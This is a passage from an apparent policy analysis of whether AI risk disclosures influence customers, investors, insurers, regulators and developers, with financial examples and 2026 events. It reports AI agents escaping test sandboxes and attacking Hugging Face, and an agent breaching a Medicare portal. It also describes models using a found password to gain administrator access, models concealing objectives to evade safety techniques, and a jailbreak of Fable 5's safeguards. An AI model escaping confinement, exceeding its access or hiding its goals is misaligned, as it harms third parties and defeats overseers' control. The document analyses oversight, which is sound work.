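Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and resists correction, leaves outsiders with even less to do. A specific warning about how a model evades monitoring would be useful to a company that runs it, because the company can limit the model's access, keep it away from important systems and watch its activity more closely. Installing updates also helps against a system that breaks into computers through ordinary software flaws, as the escaped AI agents of 2026 did when they attacked other organisations. But if a model could evade the developer that knows it best, it is hard to name a precaution that a hospital or a town council could take after reading the system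 card.

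## Customers, investors and insurers

A hospital can do little to protect itself from other people's use of a dangerous AI model, but it can decide whether to buy the model for its own staff. Business customers, investors and insurers all make choices of this kind. Unlike the general public, they have real options, the authority to choose between them, and paid staff to read long documents before they decide. But it is doubtful whether information about catastrophic risk would change their choices.

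### What a business customer needs to know

Suppose a bank wants an AI model to answer customers' emails. In a typical procurement review, the bank's security team sends the supplier a questionnaire, its lawyers negotiate a contract, and its risk team decides what staff may use the model for. The bank can approve the purchase, attach conditions or go to another supplier, and it can reconsider when the contract comes up for renewal. A system card covers only some of the questions the bank might have.

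| Question | Where the bank would look | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see our data, and does the supplier train on them? | Contract, security certificates | The bank and its customers |
| How often is the model wrong? | System card, then the bank's own trials | The bank and its customers |
| Can a malicious email trick the model into leaking data? | System card, then the bank's own trials | The bank and its customers |
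| Does the model ever exceed its permissions? | System card | The bank, sometimes outsiders |
| Could the model help someone make a pathogen? | System card | Outsiders |

The result about malicious emails fits the bank's routine. The bank loses money if the model leaks data, it can see the result before renewal, and it can easily use a failure rate to decide whether to renew. An assessor could write: "By March the bank will decide whether to renew this contract or switch to a rival. It would renew unless one malicious email in ten succeeded."

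It is hard to believe that a bank would switch models because a test showed that its current one could help a skilled biologist make a pathogen. The bank's staff may receive that result in time and understand it. But the bank, like someone who cancels a chatbot subscription, would gain almost no protection by switching, so the information has too little value to the bank to change its decision.

Most of the builders Smith and colleagues surveyed knew of system cards, so the cards do reach people who choose models. But this does not show that builders reject suppliers because of them. Better evidence would be a customer abandoning a purchase because of a test result, or a contract that let the customer leave if the developer weakened its safety framework.

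Standard contracts give some idea of which risks customers can make a developer take on. OpenAI's business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic's are comparable, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Both companies make an exception for intellectual property claims, which they promise to cover. Customers have reason to want that promise, since a copyright owner could sue them. The exception doesn't extend to bodily injury or AI-driven cyberattacks.

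People outside the contract have even less protection. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's escaped agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either when CSIS described the dispute.

Large customers have some leverage. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many big clients have no long-term contract. They can threaten to leave, but only for one of a handful of rivals. CSIS finds that large companies routinely accept liability terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier. So a customer can probably punish one developer for being worse than the others, but has little influence over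 risks that all of them impose.

Customers sometimes want less caution. In the dispute over military use of Claude, the US government, a very large customer, pushed for fewer restrictions, and President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

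Customers may still make some catastrophes less likely without intending to. A bank wants AI agents that stay within their permissions, and so does the public. To keep the bank's business, a developer may stop its agents from exceeding their permissions, which may make its models safer in general. Customers' interests overlap much less with the public's on biological weapons. They also overlap little on models that a developer uses only internally, since customers never buy them.

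### What developers told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, or S-1, on 26 October 2026, ahead of its first public sale of shares. American law requires an S-1 to disclose to investors what could reduce the value of their shares. The full document is 335 pages long (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

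Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also said that models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might make it harder for the company to measure whether they were behaving as intended. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

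OpenAI has told public investors less than Anthropic has. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026. The draft went to the regulator, so investors could not compare it with Anthropic's warnings. OpenAI had set no date for a sale by early October, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

The warnings did not deter many buyers. By the fourth day of Anthropic's sales tour, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, NDTV Profit reports. The company priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) puts the company's value after the first day of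 trading at $1.75 trillion.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that investors ignored the risk. Share prices respond to news, and these warnings were mostly old. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, as Nolan notes. The company also sold only about 6 per cent of its shares, and The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) suggests that scarcity, and not just investors' conviction, may have supported the share price.

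The general warnings also do little to change a reader's mind. A company that warns investors about a danger is harder to sue if it happens, so its lawyers have good reason to include every serious danger, regardless of how likely the company thinks it is. The test incidents are more informative, because a company that had none wouldn't have reported any.

Investors find it easier to use facts that fit into a financial forecast. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic before the filing and said that one score would fall if the S-1 contained no credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst wanted to know how much of the company's computing capacity for 2027 and 2028 was already under contract. Either piece of information would change a number in a financial model, but it is much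 harder to say which number should change in response to a warning that AI might end humanity.

Anthropic dealt with this partly by describing catastrophe as harm to its business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident involving any company's AI could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". This information fits more easily into an investor's routine, but it leaves out most of the harm to other people. It also gives investors more reason to worry about a frightening near miss than the direct damage would justify, because a near miss could lead to strict new rules.

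### Why a share price leaves out most of a catastrophe

In American securities law, a fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both its probability and its size. A 1 per cent chance that a company loses all its value could easily be material under this test. But an investor is concerned with her own loss, which is much smaller than the damage a catastrophe would do.

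The difference comes from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If a disaster has probability *p*, does damage *H* and strikes a company worth *V*, then:

Expected damage = p × H

Shareholders' expected loss, at most = p × min(H, V)

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a $20 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected damage by $50 billion, so it is well worth buying for society. But it would reduce the shareholders' expected loss by at most $5 billion, a quarter of what it costs, so shareholders who cared only about money would rather do without it, even if they understood the risk report perfectly.

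The calculation is too pessimistic for diversified investors. An index fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies would also lose money on the rest of its portfolio, so it has a financial reason to count more of the $10 trillion. It would still leave out deaths and other losses that don't affect the companies it owns.

The calculation is too optimistic when the risk is extinction. If everybody dies, every investment becomes worthless, so an investor can't protect herself by swapping AI shares for supermarket shares. A trader who expects a 10 per cent chance of extinction and otherwise enormous profits may sensibly pay a high price for Anthropic shares, so nobody can infer the probability of extinction from the share price.

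Investors also have limited ways to act on what they read. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a trust with a public-interest mission elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders can't outvote either. They can sell their shares or complain, but they can't force Anthropic to be more careful or to hurry.

Some investors will want Anthropic to move faster. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe. Anthropic has warned investors that its safety commitments could put it behind rivals. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the founders' control "deviously self-serving" and wanted a "much larger discount" on the shares, according to The Business Times. An investor could therefore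 read the safety disclosures and pay less for the shares because Anthropic might turn down profitable but dangerous work. The information would then be embedded in investors' decisions, but it would discourage caution.

Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The founders' votes make this promise more believable. But Anthropic also has about $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year, so it would be under pressure to keep selling even if no shareholder complained.

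Lenders may be better placed than shareholders to ask for caution. They can negotiate reporting duties and vetoes before lending, and they earn no extra profit if a risky project succeeds. But a lender can't lose more than the loan, so it too ignores most of the harm from a very large catastrophe.

Investors may have helped make mines safer, but a mining company can usually afford to pay for the injuries it causes. Investors are likely to be more useful for AI incidents that a company could also afford to pay for, such as a break-in at another company, than for the disasters that risk reports mainly cover.

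### How insurers use information

An underwriter decides what an insurance company will cover and at what price. She starts with how often a loss is likely to happen and how much it would cost. If a customer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $5 million loss, the expected annual loss is $50,000, and the premium has to cover that plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If she can't make a sensible estimate, she can limit the payout, exclude that kind of loss, or refuse the customer.

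Insurers have a strong reason to want information that separates careful customers from careless ones, because without it they face what economists call adverse selection. Suppose half of companies are careful, with an expected loss of $20,000 each, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $80,000 each. An underwriter who can't tell them apart has to charge each company about $50,000 before expenses. Some careful companies will find this too expensive and leave, and then $50,000 no longer covers the average loss of those that remain.

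Underwriters often can't tell AI customers apart. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI and found that it failed three parts outright, including those on the largest possible loss and the gap between what customers and insurers know. In a survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market, respondents said they had little data on how customers used AI.

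Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. These figures somewhat overstate how far insurers are withdrawing coverage, because approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but does not require it. AIG obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use the exclusions.

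A few insurers have started to sell cover made for AI:

- **Munich Re** pays out when a model falls below an agreed level of performance.
- **Armilla** covers AI errors and underperformance for up to $25 million per customer.
- **Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company** offers up to $50 million.
- **CFC** added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.
- **Beazley** asks customers about their AI governance as a condition of cover.

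Insurers seem to get the information behind these policies mainly from the customer or from their own tests. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. This makes sense because the losses these policies cover depend heavily on what a company uses the model for and who checks the model's output.

Developers' own disclosures are harder to use. A system card might report that 1 per cent of attempts to hijack a model succeed, but an underwriter also needs to know how many attempts a customer will face in a year and what each success will cost. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that public information rarely includes a test's precise conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They conclude that insurers and investors need independent auditors with access to confidential information.

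Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, similarly concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but this also made the model harder for insurers to judge. In addition, the best models' scores on public tests had become too high to tell the models apart.

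Even perfect information about each customer wouldn't protect an insurer from all of them claiming at once. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If they all run the same flawed model, it may get no claims for years and then 1,000 in a week. Insurers normally cover some customers' losses with premiums from the rest, which doesn't work when every customer has a loss at the same time.

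AI developers have the largest exposure and can't buy nearly enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though the news site Semafor notes that sources disagree about the figure. A single copyright settlement, between Anthropic and authors, came to $1.5 billion. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

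These limits weaken an insurer's interest in preventing the worst outcomes, just as limited liability weakens a shareholder's. An insurer that has promised at most $300 million would gain from a safeguard that made a disaster less likely, but not from one that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $10 billion, because it would pay $300 million either way.

When an insurer pays a claim, it shifts a loss that has already occurred. Insurers can prevent harm only by changing how customers behave, and their record at this is mixed. Fire underwriters founded America's National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its safety codes still shape how people build. But in a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped to finance ransomware gangs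 by reimbursing ransoms. AI looks more like cyber insurance than fire insurance, because an underwriter can inspect a building far more easily than a customer's software, let alone a developer's model.

Many businesses avoid anything they can't insure, so exclusions might slow the spread of AI, as CSIS fears, and reduce some risk that way. But an exclusion as broad as Berkley's applies to every model from every developer. A developer can't restore its customers' coverage by adding a safeguard or publishing a better risk report, so the exclusion gives it no new reason to be careful. The exclusion mostly changes who pays. The developer's contract leaves most of the liability with the customer, the customer's insurer declines to cover it, and if the customer can't afford the damages, the victims go uncompensated.

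## Regulators and legislators

Insurers and investors leave most of the harm from a catastrophe out of their calculations because they wouldn't have to pay for it. Public officials are supposed to consider all of it, and a few of them can make a company change or withdraw a model. In principle, those few are the best readers a risk report could have. During 2026, officials in Brussels, Washington and several American states began to use their powers over frontier AI developers, mostly after something had gone wrong. There is little sign that a routine risk report prompted any of these actions.

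### Who can stop a model

The European AI Office has the clearest powers. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it normally begins by requesting documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a suspected systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require safeguards or take the model off the market.

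A European official can therefore decide, based on a developer's documents, whether to accept them or test the model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for such tests.

No official in California or New York has comparable powers. The offices that receive companies' reports can't block a release. The attorneys general can only sue, although a judge can then order a company to stop doing something unlawful.

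In 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. So a state can stop a model in principle, but it has to persuade a judge first, and a report showing only that the model is dangerous may not be enough.

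The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that five major American developers have agreed to give CAISI access before release, and that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law and no power to delay a release after a bad result.

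On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that the order expressly does not create any compulsory licence or approval. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

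Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department found a way to use export law to stop a model. Until then, a developer could reasonably have concluded that nobody in Washington had that power.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use, on 9 June. The release included safeguards meant to block the most dangerous hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of these safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic.

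On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to those conversations. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

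A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government contacted the company on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an administration adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request.

Early that evening, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States, because the government treats giving a foreigner access as an export. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the government's power to require this to a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

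Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody had objected, according to Axios' source close to the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had clearly stated at launch that jailbreaks were possible. Officials could therefore have known this on 9 June. On 11 June, a chief executive they were already talking to gave them a worked example. This fits the theory's claim that information has to reach people within their ordinary routine, although the sequence alone can't show that the call caused the order.

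Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the government's decision "wasn't based on a phone call." He credited an evaluation of the risks and, when asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). The government may well have had test results, since Anthropic says it worked with American officials on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But if those results were bad enough to justify taking the model down, it is hard to see why nobody objected earlier.

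Officials also had older reasons for distrust. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of those allowed to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. The tip probably affected the timing, because sources for both Fortune and Axios say the calls set events in motion, but it is much less clear how far it changed officials' minds.

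It is also unclear whether the tip was good information. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the few flaws it had seen the model find this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who agreed that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. If Anthropic is right, the finding had almost no value for this decision, because officials can't use a result that several models would produce to decide which one to stop.

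Tech Policy Press reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for named organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. This reversal was possible because Anthropic could switch the models off and on again. If it had published their weights for anyone to download, officials would have had to decide before 9 June.

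US officials did act before the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered the model only to partners the administration had approved. Their article describes pressure from the administration but no particular finding about the model, so the case shows that officials can intervene in time but not what information they need to do it.

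Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". But no published rule specifies which findings would lead to a restriction, and Kessler said that, unlike licence applications, letters like Lutnick's don't need sign-off from other departments. The power may also not survive a court challenge. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

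### The attack on Hugging Face

Officials learned about the year's best-known AI incident from its victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

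By the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. Bonta has stressed that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. OpenAI's report may have helped his investigators, but the attack had been public for more than a month when the report appeared.

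California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state calls this a public nuisance and an unfair or fraudulent business practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

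California could have brought both kinds of claim before SB 53 existed, and there is no sign so far of a penalty under SB 53 itself. But because OpenAI is accused of misleading people, its published safety promises could be used as evidence in court, even if no official had acted on them beforehand.

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). By then he had the published reports and nearly two months of news coverage, and we can't tell from the timing which of them influenced his decision. An inquiry allows senators to demand answers from a company but not to suspend a model.

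The European AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. One set of questions went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

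Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but also says that companies needn't answer "simple" requests about AI systems, which are covered by a separate procedure. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that these requests were headed "Simple request for information", but the largest developers still answered them.

Accounts differ on why the AI Office sent the first requests. etailment links the requests to AI agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If that report is right, this is a rare case of officials reading developers' documents and acting on what was missing. But the questions covered general duties and went out about three weeks after the Office gained its powers, so they may also have been the start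 of ordinary supervision.

The reason for the next round of questions is clearer. On 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but the reports didn't give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. By her account, then, compulsory incident reports contributed to an official act, though only a request for more information.

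In September, a Commission spokesman warned developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. In November, Virkkunen still described opening an investigation as only a possibility.

The Commission may also struggle to use its strongest powers against incidents during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model escapes and affects the European market. Even if courts accept this, an order to withdraw a model from the market does little about one that its developer has never released.

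### The Medicare breach and the FTC inquiry

In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not receive a report until September. If officials had known in June, they could have secured the portal and warned other agencies, and a public warning might also have helped Hugging Face.

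OpenAI may not have known in June either. In September, after reviewing its models' past behaviour, it disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Virkkunen has also said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company discovers it, so the deadline can't speed up reports of incidents the company hasn't noticed.

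The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law on unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so that disclosure can't have prompted it, although the inquiry looked like a response to the summer's incidents when it was confirmed. It remains unclear what did prompt it. The FTC doesn't approve AI models before release and would have to bring a case to stop one.

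### What officials had to go on

| Official act in 2026 | Information behind it | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 (June) | Private tip from Amazon and calls from other companies; officials cite a risk evaluation | Three days after release |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request (June) | Unclear | Before wider release |
| FTC inquiry (confirmed in September) | Unclear | Before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident |
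| AI Office's first requests (August) | Possibly incidents, or gaps in voluntary disclosures | Soon after its powers began |
| California subpoenas and then sues OpenAI (September and November) | Hugging Face attack, first disclosed by the victim | After the harm |
| Senate inquiry (September) | Hugging Face attack, by then covered in the press and in published reports | After the harm |
| AI Office's second requests (November) | Compulsory incident reports and the press | After the harm |

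The Medicare breach isn't in the table because it is not clear what Australian officials did after they received the report.

None of these cases clearly began with a routine risk report such as a system card. But the cases that become public are a biased sample, so officials may use such reports more than these cases suggest. Journalists have nothing to report when an official reads a Model Report and is satisfied, or when she quietly persuades a developer to fix a safeguard before launch. Some of CAISI's assessments may have led to such fixes. Good evidence that officials use routine reports would be a release date that changed because of a CAISI test, or an AI Office request in which officials quoted a Model Report.

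The late timing is harder to attribute to biased sampling. Compulsory incident reports mostly describe harm that has already happened, so they can help officials prevent only later incidents. A routine report could give earlier warning, but only if someone with authority read it before the release or the risky test.

### What legislators learned

Legislators can use older information because they don't decide about one model at a time. They also respond to events. In September Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. His office's account of their letter mentions insiders' warnings and reports of critical safety incidents at several companies, but not system cards or safety frameworks.

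Trump's June order is probably the best example of information about a model's abilities changing policy. Mondaq attributes the order to the arrival of models, including Anthropic's Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws. Anthropic had said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and had coordinated with national security agencies when it introduced Mythos in April. But officials might have reacted the same way if they had learned about these abilities from their own tests or an attack.

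The order mainly asked for more information, as did Bonta's subpoena and both rounds of European questions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider complained that lawmakers respond to failed disclosure by requiring more of it, and some of these requests look like examples. The European requests are easier to defend because the AI Office can use the answers to decide whether to evaluate a model.

Members of Congress also have to supervise the officials who restrict models, which requires knowing what those officials knew. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Another Democrat, Pramila Jayapal, asked Kessler whether Jassy had raised concerns about Fable's safeguards before Lutnick wrote his letter, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. The letter couldn't have helped her much, because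 according to Anthropic it gave no specific details of the danger.

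## Developers, their staff and their competitors

Most of the readers discussed so far can reduce catastrophic risk only by changing what the developer does. So an assessor also has to check the second half of the action cycle, which is whether the developer notices how readers react and then changes a decision. The sentence about A and B also works with the developer as the decision-maker: "On Thursday the company will choose between releasing the model and delaying it; it would release, but would delay if it expected its largest customers to leave."

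If developers often change their behavior before publishing because they expect readers to react, disclosure could work even though hardly anyone reads system cards. But this motive is hard to prove, because a company that becomes more careful before it publishes looks much the same whether it feared its readers or found a problem.

### How a reaction reaches the developer

A cancelled subscription doesn't show why the customer left, and a share price is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026 and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors were selling AI shares in general at about the same time, so Anthropic's managers had little reason to treat the fall as investors' reaction to their safety reports.

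Job candidates are easier to understand because they can explain their choices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. "Almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

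This channel suits a developer well because the developer wants the recruits and the recruits give their reasons. But in this passage Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company that changed, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic's example improves the industry. thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

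A reaction also has to come before the developer commits to a decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version of its safety framework in force since July, gives outsiders little to react to before each main decision about a model.

| Decision | What Anthropic promises to publish about the model | Can outsiders react first? |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Nothing specific to the model | Only to earlier models and general plans |
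| Use it internally | A risk analysis, within 30 days of finding that it could pose significantly greater risks than models already analysed | Often not |
| Release it | A risk analysis, if it is significantly more capable than models already analysed | Rarely, since the analysis accompanies the release |

Anthropic also publishes a longer Risk Report every three to six months. Outsiders who read one can influence the next model more easily than they can influence the models the report covers.

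Some people inside the company read the Risk Report before it is published and have more power. Anthropic's experts draft it and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for later development and releases. So at least two readers have a decision to make, even if nobody outside the company reads the report. They might have asked for the same analysis without planning to publish it, but Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the policy's third version that writing a forerunner of these reports in 2025 improved its understanding of the risks.

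### The telltale heart

Writers on disclosure call it the "telltale heart effect" when a company changes its behaviour because it expects people to notice what it discloses. The name comes from Edgar Allan Poe's story *The Tell-Tale Heart*, in which a murderer confesses because he believes visiting policemen can hear his victim's heart beating under the floor. The effect is an anticipatory response, so it depends on how attentive the company thinks its readers are, and they may be much less attentive than it fears.

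A company that cares only about money would take a precaution if:

q × L > C

Here *q* is the company's own estimate of the chance that readers will notice if it leaves out the precaution, *L* is what it would lose if they did, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Suppose the precaution costs $10 million and a scandal over leaving it out would cost $500 million. The company takes the precaution if it thinks the chance of a scandal is above 2 per cent, even if the true chance is 0.1 per cent.

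This is the best argument that disclosure can work with very few readers, but it also suggests that the effect may fade. Poe's murderer confesses on the spot, whereas an AI developer publishes system cards repeatedly and may lower its estimate of *q* if nobody reacts to the first ten. To last, the effect probably needs an occasional attentive reader.

The ideal test for the effect would compare similar companies with and without a duty to disclose, as researchers did with British companies' carbon emissions. That is hard with frontier AI because there are so few developers, and California's law already covers the leading American ones. An assessor mostly has to take one decision at a time and ask what the company would have done if it had not had to disclose.

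### Would the pauses have happened anyway?

OpenAI's August 2026 training pause is weak evidence on whether companies change their behaviour because they expect it to be seen. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. Hugging Face had made the July attack on its systems public a month before the pause, so OpenAI was already dealing with publicity.

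The next pause followed a smaller incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

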